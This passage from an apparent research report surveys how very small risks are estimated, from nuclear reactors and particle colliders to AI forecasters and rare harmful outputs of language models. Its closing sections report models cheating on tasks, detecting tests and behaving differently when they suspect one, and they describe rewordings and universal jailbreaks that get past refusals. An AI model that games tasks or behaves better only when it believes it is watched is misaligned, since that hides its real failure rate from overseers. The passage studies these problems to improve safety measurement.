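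The 1975 estimate holds up reasonably well. At a risk of 1 in 20,000, we would expect about one accident by now, with an 8% chance of three or more. If the average risk had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of three or more would be only about 1 in 870. So the engineers' early figure was probably somewhat too low, but it was much closer to the truth than the NASA managers' figure.

The industry replies that nobody should apply this average to a particular reactor. Chernobyl had a Soviet design that could become more reactive as its cooling water boiled away, and it lacked the strong containment building that surrounds most Western reactors. Fukushima Daiichi stood on a coast exposed to tsunamis, behind a seawall that was too low. After Three Mile Island, operators improved their training and control rooms. A modern reactor far from the sea shares few of these weaknesses.

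The point about comparison classes is fair, but the insurer could tell wooden workshops from concrete offices before any building burned down. If the industry removes each plant from the comparison after it melts down, the remaining plants will always have a record free of meltdowns. To use this argument properly, the industry would have to identify in advance which operating reactors belong to the dangerous class.

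Fukushima also shows how a shared cause can disable backups. The earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the tsunami then flooded most of its emergency generators. Several reactors lost cooling at once. An engineer who multiplied the small chances of each generator failing on its own would have judged the loss of nearly all of them almost impossible.

Operating experience can't confirm the figures for the newest designs. Four hundred reactors of such a design would have to run for 7,500 years without an accident to bring the upper bound on the risk down to 1 in a million per reactor-year. Until then, confidence in that number has to rest on the calculation.

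### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated probability describes the risk only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the overall risk is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose engineers calculate a 1-in-10,000 risk of a hazard that would kill a million people. The government thinks there is a 5% chance that their model is seriously flawed, and that the risk would be 2% if it were.

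- **Sound model:** 95% × 0.01% = 0.0095%.
- **Flawed model:** 5% × 2% = 0.1%.

The total risk is 0.1095%, or about 1 in 900, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong. The expected number of deaths rises from 100 to 1,095, which makes removing the hazard slightly better than saving 1,000 lives through roads and hospitals.

The effect grows as the calculated risk shrinks. Ord and colleagues consider a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is flawed, the total risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. The same correction would hardly change a risk of 10%.

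Ord and colleagues divide the possible mistakes into three kinds. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it. The model may leave something out. The designers of the bomb in Castle Bravo, a 1954 American nuclear test, overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium, and it yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. Or the arithmetic may be wrong. Ord and colleagues cite studies in which hospital staff got roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong, and a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors.

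Their main example is the safety of particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. An analysis for an American collider, the RHIC, put the risk from one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument for that figure had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is over a million times the calculated risk.

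The RHIC analysis did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth or the Moon. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous such collisions are. They corrected for this and still got a risk below one in a trillion per year. The episode supports the claim that experts miss flaws, but it also shows that a conclusion can hold despite a serious flaw in the analysis.

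*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same argument to the Large Hadron Collider, where one physicist had spoken of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. A judge could safely ignore a risk that small if the figure were right, but the chance that a physicist has made a mistake is vastly greater than that. The figure is therefore evidence of the physicist's confidence and of almost nothing about the actual risk.

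### Objections to the model-error argument

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to choose the two extra numbers. The table shows the total risk when the calculated risk is 1 in 10,000.

| Chance that the model is flawed | Total if the risk is then 0.1% | Total if it is then 2% | Total if it is then 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 910 |
| 5% | 1 in 6,900 | 1 in 910 | 1 in 200 |
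| 20% | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 50 |

Several of these combinations might be reasonable, yet the totals range from about 1 in 9,200 to 1 in 50. An official could adjust the inputs to get a particular answer. The argument is therefore much more useful for showing that a tiny number is unreliable than for replacing it.

The evidence on error rates doesn't settle the value of the first input. Many errors in published papers are misprints or rounding mistakes that hardly affect the conclusion, and a nurse's mistake with a drug dose has little to do with a physicist's theory. Ord and colleagues also cite a 2007 study by Cokol, Iossifov and others on retractions. Its statistical model implied that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Ord and colleagues regard the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate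 of serious flaws, but they accept that rates may differ between sciences. A safety report that several independent teams have checked should also be more reliable than an average paper.

The second input, the risk that someone would estimate after learning only that the model was wrong, is harder still, because it is close to the judgement that the model was supposed to replace. Past cases can help, but a hazard that has never happened has no historical rate to use. For a nuclear reactor, the government might use the historical rate of about 1 in 5,000 per year. With a 5% chance of a flawed model, a calculated risk of 1 in 10,000 would then rise by only about 5%, but a calculated risk of 1 in a million would become about 1 in 90,000.

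Engineers often make cautious assumptions, so a flawed model may be as likely to overstate a risk as to understate it. Ord and colleagues reply that when the calculated risk is extremely low, almost any other value is higher. This argument is weaker at 1 in 10,000, because the true risk could easily be 1 in a million. But even if a flaw always meant that there was no risk at all, a 5% chance of one would lower the estimate by only 5%, whereas the same chance of a flaw that hid a much larger risk could multiply the estimate.

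Another objection is that the argument forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also cite lotteries as evidence that people can sometimes correctly calculate probabilities below one in a million. A lottery operator knows how many tickets there are and how the draw works, and can check the theory against thousands of draws, whereas a reactor designer has much less to check against.

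Officials still have to decide whether to license the reactor or switch on the collider. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that they must use imprecise and contested probabilities when doing nothing is also a choice. That is true, but the government could also spend money on reducing the chance that the model is flawed. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculation and assigning a team of critics to argue that the risk is real.

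They also recommend building several independent arguments for the same conclusion. A later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments. First, microscopic black holes would quickly evaporate. Second, if they didn't, those from natural collisions would keep an electric charge, which would make them stop inside the Earth, and they would already have done their damage there. Third, if both points were wrong, any black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. Like the dam's second motor, each argument helps only to the extent that a single mistake wouldn't defeat the others too.

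Finally, a model that predicts disasters often predicts smaller mishaps too, and those happen often enough to test the model. If the dam's engineers are right that each motor fails in 1 spring out of 100, a company with 500 such dams should see about ten single-motor failures a year. If it sees 50, the engineers' figure for losing both motors is too low by a factor of at least 25. If it sees ten, but in one case finds water in the second motor as well, the engineers have found a shared cause before it burst a dam.

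## Do AI forecasters do better than people on rare events?

There is hardly any evidence about how accurate AI forecasters are on probabilities below 1%. On ordinary questions, the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best people. They are also faster. If a government doubts an engineer's figure and wants a second opinion, an AI system can research the question in half an hour, while a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars.

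### How a language model produces a forecast

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system from the investment firm Bridgewater. It answers a yes-or-no question in four steps:

1. Ten copies of a language model search the news separately. Each chooses its own search terms and can search again after reading the results.
2. Each copy writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability.
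3. The system averages the ten probabilities. A "supervisor" model then looks for disagreements between the copies and searches for facts that might settle them. Its own answer replaces the average only if it reports high confidence.
4. The system multiplies the log odds by √3, or about 1.73, which moves the probability away from 50%.

The last step corrects for language models' tendency to forecast too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues found that the models often forecast 60% when 85% would be right, and suspect that training on human ratings causes this. In one example, a model forecast whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold a world record a month later. It used the 14 years the record had stood to estimate a 0.13% chance of his losing it in any week, or about 0.6% over the month. It had some reason to go higher, because swimmers break more records at major events and the Paris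 Olympics were about to start. But it then lowered its forecast that the record would stand from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown events, which left a 3% chance of a new record, about five times the base rate.

The correction improved the average Brier score more than averaging the ten forecasts did. It also has a huge effect on small probabilities.

| Forecast before correction | Forecast after correction |
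|---|---|
| 40% | 33% |
| 10% | 2.2% |
| 3% | 1 in 410 |
| 1% | 1 in 2,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 8.5 million |

The test scores support the top of this table much better than the bottom. Most of the improvement came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%. Moving a correct forecast from 99.5% to 99.9% improves its Brier score by only 0.000024, so the scores would barely change if the correction were badly wrong for rare events. A multiplier of 2.27, which would have scored slightly better overall than 1.73, would turn a forecast of 1% into 1 in 34,000 instead of 1 in 2,900.

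False confidence can also arise before the correction. If all ten copies rely on the same mistaken article, they will agree, and the correction will push their mistaken estimate even closer to zero. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that AI forecasters are sometimes too confident in their reasoning and sometimes apply probability incorrectly. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes such systems.

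### Accuracy on ordinary questions

The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest open to people and machines. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the contest that ended in September 2026. No AI had won before. In August, when AI systems held five of the top ten places, de Neufville cautioned that such contests are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

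*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a more direct comparison. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. In the individual rankings, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten.

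Superforecasters may have lost their lead as well. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its main test. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It reports that language models have not matched superforecasters in its work for clients, but admits that its sample is small.

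None of these results shows who is better below 1%, because rare events hardly affect an average Brier score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 100 questions, half about coin flips and half about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but says 50% for every coin flip loses to one who says 5% for every rare event and does somewhat better than chance on the coin flips. If the rare events had a 1% chance instead, predicting them all perfectly, rather than saying 1% for each, would improve the average score by only 0.005. Bots and professionals could therefore have tied even if either group is much better at small probabilities.

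AI forecasters also seem to share some human blind spots. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Alexander cites this as one of many times that both groups have underestimated AI progress. A minister who hears the same low number from people and from an AI shouldn't treat it as two independent opinions.

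### Where more capable models did worse

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested 29 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, on forecasting quantities that grow faster and faster but may suddenly stop growing or fall, such as cases in an epidemic.

For each quantity, a model gave five values, ranging from one that the outcome should fall below 10% of the time to one that it should exceed 10% of the time. The researchers scored the whole distribution and used a rank correlation to compare the models' accuracy with their general capability. The correlation is +1 if the more capable model is always more accurate and −1 if it is always less accurate.

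| Forecast | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strategy game, 30 turns ahead | +0.67 |
| Strategy game, 210 turns ahead | −0.42 |
| US measles cases before the vaccine, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| US measles cases before the vaccine, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Covid-19 cases | −0.54 |
| US house prices from 2005, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Prices during hyperinflation | −0.59 |
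| Simulated epidemic | −0.62 |
| Simulated steady growth with a sudden fall | +0.61 |

More capable models were better at short-range forecasts and worse at long-range ones. The last two rows suggest that the cause is accelerating growth combined with a sudden change, since a sudden fall after steady growth did not cause the problem.

The errors were mainly in the upper tail. In the game, on questions where a decline was common, the correlation for the highest of the five values fell from +0.78 at short range to −0.57 at long range. The correlation for the lowest value did not reverse. The more capable models detected the growth better but extended it further, so their highest values were far above the outcome when growth stopped. In the measles data, those high values matched the worst seasons better but were much too high for the mild seasons, which were more common.

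The correlations rank the models but don't show how large their errors were. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, it mentioned that a currency reform could stabilize them but still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high. A separate test compared versions of Llama 3.1 before and after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. On series with a sudden fall, this training made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one.

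Telling the models what the numbers represented did not reliably help. Naming the country and start date changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39 for Covid-19. The hyperinflation results did not change when the country was named, even though the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks.

A yes-or-no tournament would not have shown any of this. When Merrill and colleagues converted the same game forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts about a single threshold and calculated Brier scores, the more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.50. Someone who chose a model by its tournament rank could therefore end up with one that is bad at estimating how large an epidemic might get.

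The researchers chose the house-price, hyperinflation and Covid-19 data because a sudden change had occurred, so those results don't show how often models fail in practice. The measles data don't have this problem, but the 95% interval for the 20-week correlation is wide, from −0.69 to −0.03. The effect did not appear for influenza, which spreads less explosively. There seems to be no published retest on models released since Claude Opus 4.6.

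The study also didn't look beyond the outer 10% on each side, and a 10% event is a thousand times more likely than a 1-in-10,000 event. Even at 10%, calibration could be poor. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) cites an analysis of the same game that found a large error in the longest forecasts, 180 to 210 turns ahead. The model gave each player's treasury a 10% chance of ending below a certain level, and about half of them did. It greatly underestimated the risk of a collapse, which is the opposite of its error in the upper tail.

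People might have done no better. Ten people tried 24 of the game questions, and their average forecast scored about as well as spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. Lee and colleagues treat this as a trial run for a larger study.

### Forecasts below 5%

There seems to be no public test of whether AI forecasts are calibrated at 1 in 1,000 or lower, and no detailed test of forecasts below 5%. The closest evidence is about whether models give extreme probabilities at all.

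*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared models' forecasts with prediction-market prices, but only for outcomes that happened. The models were given market data, yet when the market was almost certain, they rarely gave equally extreme probabilities. Giving "yes" less than 99% means giving "no" more than 1%, so this is some evidence that models avoid very small probabilities. It doesn't show that they are wrong to avoid them, because looking only at outcomes that happened favours extreme forecasts.

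Some researchers also suspect that models favour round numbers. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested an instruction telling models not to use round numbers unnecessarily. Models were asked for an answer between 0% and 100%. A model that uses only whole percentages can't express a 1-in-10,000 risk, just as Kalshi's traders couldn't with whole-cent prices.

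*Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) offers a possible way to avoid rounding. A language model assigns a probability to each answer it might write, and this method averages all of those answers, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking only the most likely one. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of writing "0%" and a 1% chance of writing "1%". The average is 1 in 10,000, a number the model would never write itself. But if it also had a 1-in-1,000 chance of writing "10%", the average would double. So the result can depend on a few unlikely answers, and how often a model would write "1%" may be unrelated to the risk of a dam failing.

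There is also little evidence about how the format of a question affects AI forecasts. Lee and colleagues added to some questions a condition that changed nothing about the game, and Claude Opus 4.5's average Brier score changed only from 0.169 to 0.165. That is mildly reassuring about wording, but it doesn't test whether a model would give a different answer in percentages than in the "1 in X" format.

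Researchers could test this cheaply by giving a model each of the four possible versions of the extinction survey thousands of times. Each run could start afresh, so earlier answers wouldn't influence later ones. The model might have read about the original survey, though, so the researchers would also need new questions.

### What AI could add

The easiest use of AI is to check whether forecasts contradict each other. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* describes a system that keeps the probabilities of competing outcomes, such as different candidates winning an election, from adding up to more than 100%. A similar check could expose a model that never goes below 1%. If it gives a dam a 1% chance of failing this year and a 1% chance of failing in each month, the monthly figures imply an annual risk of about 11%. But a model or a person can give consistent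 forecasts and still overestimate every small risk.

The quickest way to test an AI's accuracy is to ask it about past events, because the outcomes are already known. A researcher can ask thousands of questions about 2024 and score the answers the same day. However, the AI must not see anything published after the forecast date, and this is hard to ensure. When Alur and colleagues searched for a chess player's ranking as of July 2024, the search tool returned a page that mentioned tournament results from 2025. They estimated that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information. With one model, leaks affected 57% of the questions and invalidated its apparently record-breaking score.

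Leaks could distort a test of rare events even more. Suppose a researcher asks about 10,000 past hazards, each of which had a 1-in-1,000 chance of striking, and ten of them struck. If the AI has seen later reports of three of those disasters, it will seem to have foreseen 30% of them, although only 0.03% of the questions leaked. Leaks are also likely to reveal more disasters than non-events, because a dam that bursts gets much more news coverage than one that holds.

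Questions about the future avoid this problem, and an AI can answer far more of them than a person can. Every month, it could estimate the chance that each of 10,000 companies will default in the next month, which would make 120,000 forecasts a year. If it gave 1 in 10,000 for all of them and was right, about 12 companies would default. A single recession could still distort the count. Credit analysts also already have decades of data on defaults, so a good result might only show that the AI can look up a base rate.

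Simulated worlds could provide the most direct test. Lee and colleagues use Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations build cities, trade and fight. They stop a game at turn 60, give the forecaster a written report and ask what will happen later. So far they have scored forecasts against a single continuation of each game, but they propose rerunning each game many times from that point with different random numbers. If a civilization collapsed in ten of 100,000 reruns, its chance of collapse would be about 1 in 10,000.

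The researcher could then do what no real-world tournament can, and compare the forecast with the probability itself instead of waiting for an outcome. A forecaster who said 1% would be wrong by a factor of 100, and a few dozen such questions could show whether the forecaster regularly made errors this large. However, the reruns start from the full state of the game, while the forecaster sees only a report. If the report leaves out a hidden army, a sensible forecast could differ greatly from the frequency in the reruns. Averaging over many games with similar reports would give a fairer comparison.

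The game is hard for current models even without rare events. Nine models that Lee and colleagues examined closely averaged a Brier score of 0.264 on yes-or-no questions about the most distant turns, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by forecasting 50% every time.

A model that learned to forecast Freeciv well might still do badly on real disasters. The game has fixed rules and computer opponents that follow set routines, so only events its programmers allowed for can happen. A reactor can fail, or a new pandemic can spread, in ways nobody has thought of. *CivWorldBench* (2026), a later benchmark based on the same game, warns that good performance on it does not validate policy recommendations for human societies.

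## Can the rate of an AI model's own rare failures be measured?

Researchers can send an AI model the same query thousands of times and count the harmful answers, whereas forecasters can't rerun the world to see how often a disaster happens. The model's answers vary because it usually chooses each word partly at random. With enough runs, researchers can check a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

Developers need to know rates this small because a failure that happens once in 10,000 queries becomes routine over millions of them.

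The failure rate in real use depends on which queries people send and which answers the model happens to give. Some researchers hold the query fixed and study the answers. Others vary the query and make the model always choose the most likely next word, so the two groups' figures measure different things.

### Counting failures

The simplest method is to run the model many times and divide the number of failures by the number of runs. If 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful, the estimated rate is 1 in 1,000, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 540. If none are harmful, the rule of three puts the upper bound at 3 in 10,000, so the true rate could still be above 1 in 10,000.

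Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tried to measure this rate with 313 harmful requests, such as a request for help tricking people into revealing their bank details. They sent each request 10,000 times to five openly available models trained to refuse them, and used another model to judge the answers. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer. In the first column, each model answered each request once and always chose the most likely next word.

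| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column, but after 10,000 answers to each request, the share of requests on which Llama had failed was ten percentage points higher. The last column shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000, not the rate of harmful answers. A request with a 1-in-10,000 chance of failure per answer has a 63% chance of being counted there.

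Plain sampling soon requires a very large number of answers as failures get rarer. This test used over three million answers per model. Researchers would need around ten million answers for each request to estimate a one-in-a-million rate to within a factor of about two.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common on purpose and then corrects for it. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer to a request 1 time in 10,000. A researcher could estimate that rate in four steps:

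1. Alter a copy of the model so that it gives the same answer 1 time in 5.
2. Collect 500 answers from the copy. About 100 will be harmful.
3. Give each harmful answer a weight, which is the probability that the original model would write it divided by the probability that the copy would. Here the weight is 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of answers. The weights add up to 0.05, and 0.05/500 is 1 in 10,000.

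At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, plain sampling would need about a million answers to produce 100 failures. The harmful answers differ, and each has its own weight. Researchers can calculate these weights because a language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next.

Angell and colleagues made their altered copies by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity, which pushed it toward harmful answers. Their estimates generally matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, so outsiders can't use it on a model that its developer keeps private.

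The evidence for this accuracy also stops at around 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers per request, and left out requests that produced no harmful answers in that sample. Some of their estimates are far smaller, including 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, and plain sampling can't confirm them. If the altered copy almost never writes a kind of harmful answer that the original writes, the estimate will usually be too low, and the sample may contain no sign of the problem.

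Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had earlier found a way to check estimates of much smaller probabilities. They used tiny language models, with one, two or four layers of processing, and asked how often random text would lead a model to produce a particular next token (a word or part of a word). To get answers to check against, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model for each of eight kinds of text, then picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The rarest of these tokens came up only about four times each, so their measured probabilities are imprecise.

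Each method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once. Two versions of importance sampling, which looked for inputs more likely to produce the token, gave the best estimates. Two other methods, which extrapolated from the model's internal activity, did less well, and one was barely better than guessing the same number for every token.

To estimate the probability of a failure with importance sampling, researchers have to find inputs that cause it, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that uses a standard cryptographic formula to turn its input into a scrambled code. Nobody could find an input that produces a particular code, yet the code's probability is easy to estimate because the codes behave as if they were random. Researchers might similarly miss a failure that someone had deliberately hidden in a model.

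### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Forecasters can break a disaster into steps and judge the probability of each one. Splitting does the same for a model's failures, except that researchers measure the probabilities. They need a score for how close each run came to failure. Suppose the score goes from 0 to 100, where 100 is a failure.

1. Run the model on 1,000 random inputs and find the score that the top 100 reach, say 40.
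2. Discard the other 900. Make copies of the top 100 with small random changes, rejecting any change that takes the score below 40, until there are 1,000 inputs again.
3. Find the score that the top 100 of the new group reach, say 65, and repeat.
4. If the top tenth reaches 100 in the fourth round, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000.

A probability of 1 in a billion would take only nine rounds to estimate. But the random changes must keep each group typical of the inputs that naturally score that high. Otherwise, the fractions that survive each round won't multiply to the right probability.

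Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested splitting on the same models and range of probabilities as Wu and Hilton. Changing text by a small amount is difficult, so they changed the numbers inside the model just before it chose a token. They had to assume a distribution for those numbers, and they traced some of their worst underestimates to that assumption.

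Importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest tokens and gave an estimate of zero. One of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

The choice of the best method therefore depends on which errors are more costly. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the formula

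*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1,

where *p* is the true probability and *q* is the estimate. This penalty depends only on the ratio between the two, so, unlike the Brier score, it treats a hundredfold error as serious however small the probabilities are. It is also lopsided. Estimating a 1% risk as 1 in 10,000 costs about 94, while estimating a 1-in-10,000 risk as 1% costs only 3.6.

Parulekar and Liu found that the method that guessed too high beat splitting under this formula. When they penalized errors in both directions about equally, splitting won or roughly tied. A developer who mainly fears missing a disaster might prefer the method that guesses high, while one who would have to withdraw a useful model after a false alarm might prefer splitting.

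The formula also gives an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Someone testing a real model wouldn't know those probabilities, so importance sampling may be less useful in practice than its win suggests. Parulekar and Liu proposed a penalty that stays finite at zero and needs no such adjustment.

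### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used it to forecast failures that a small test is unlikely to include. Queries differ enormously in how likely they are to draw a harmful answer, and much of the risk often comes from the worst few. Their method has four steps:

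1. Measure each test query's probability *p* of causing a failure.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
3. Convert each probability to the score −ln(−ln *p*), and plot it against the logarithm of how rare such a query is.
4. Draw a straight line through the ten points and extend it to the number of queries expected in real use.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries typically has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of causing a failure, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If the points lie on a straight line, it will shrink by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

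| Number of queries | Failure probability of the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A developer could therefore test 1,000 queries, see no failures, and still learn that a million queries will probably include one that often causes a failure.

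Jones and colleagues wanted to measure very small probabilities without drawing a huge number of samples, so they chose one harmful sentence for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and calculated the probability that the model would write exactly that sentence. This method is quick, but it doesn't count the other ways the model could give the same information. In a smaller test, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a telltale keyword. The typical forecast in that test was off by a factor of only about 1.5.

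The main test covered two of Anthropic's Claude models and the raw versions they were developed from. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the right answer, and 34% were too low. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

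To reliably tell 1% from 1 in 10,000, a forecast must be off by less than a factor of ten in either direction. More than a quarter of the forecasts in the main test missed by more than that. The average error across all forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average error in absolute terms was less than two percentage points.

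Angell and colleagues also forecast the highest failure rates among new queries, using rates they had estimated with importance sampling. They used a random 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest failure rates in the other 70%, and their predictions were close. This was an easy test, since the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and would have contained many rewordings of the same requests.

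The straight line can be badly wrong if real use includes a rare kind of query that the test lacks. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that is likely to obey a forbidden request for one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, so the line would describe only the ordinary prompts, but ten billion prompts in real use would contain about 100 of the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on toxic messages from real users, forecasting the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

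Their solution is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small "test" group and a large "deployment" group, used the test group to forecast the worst cases in the deployment group, and trained the model so that these forecasts would be more accurate. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this made the squared error about 60 times smaller for new passwords, so the typical error was about eight times smaller. On the toxic messages, where they tried to change the model as little as possible, the squared error was only about three times smaller.

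Training of this kind could improve the scores without making the model safer. In the password game, the score covered only the first token, so a trained model might still have revealed the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a model with four billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The password appeared in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards. They didn't train any model with more than eight billion parameters, and they leave the most capable models to future work.

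### When real queries differ from test queries

Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and real ones come from the same source, but even a small difference in wording can change the failure rate. Angell and colleagues used another model, Grok-3, to reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without deliberate tricks. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated failure rate of Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. If one user in 100 used wording like that, the overall rate for the request would be at least 0.28%. A researcher who tested only the original wording would probably see no failures.

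People who look for failures on purpose can send the same request thousands of times, or change it in response to what works. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) employs experts to look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government announcement, the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models.

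That is an improvement of about 40 times in the effort an attack takes, which a failure rate per query doesn't measure. Once an attacker has a working jailbreak, most of their harmful requests may succeed, even if the failure rate across all users is 1 in 10,000.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently during a test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report that models often mention being tested and occasionally change their behaviour in response. Such changes could make a measured failure rate meaningless.

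Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 99% of test runs, researchers will measure a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The rate in real use could be close to 1%, and running more of the same tests would make researchers more confident in the wrong number.

Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test doesn't remove all the runs in which it recognizes one. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the think tank IAPS, cites AISI's testing of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

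There is evidence that tests can overstate failures as well as understate them. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling the models they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was for changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

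A forum post by peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports a larger effect in one test where models could cheat. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7% of runs, but cut cheating by the previous version only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative. The added line also hinted at what the test measured, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's.

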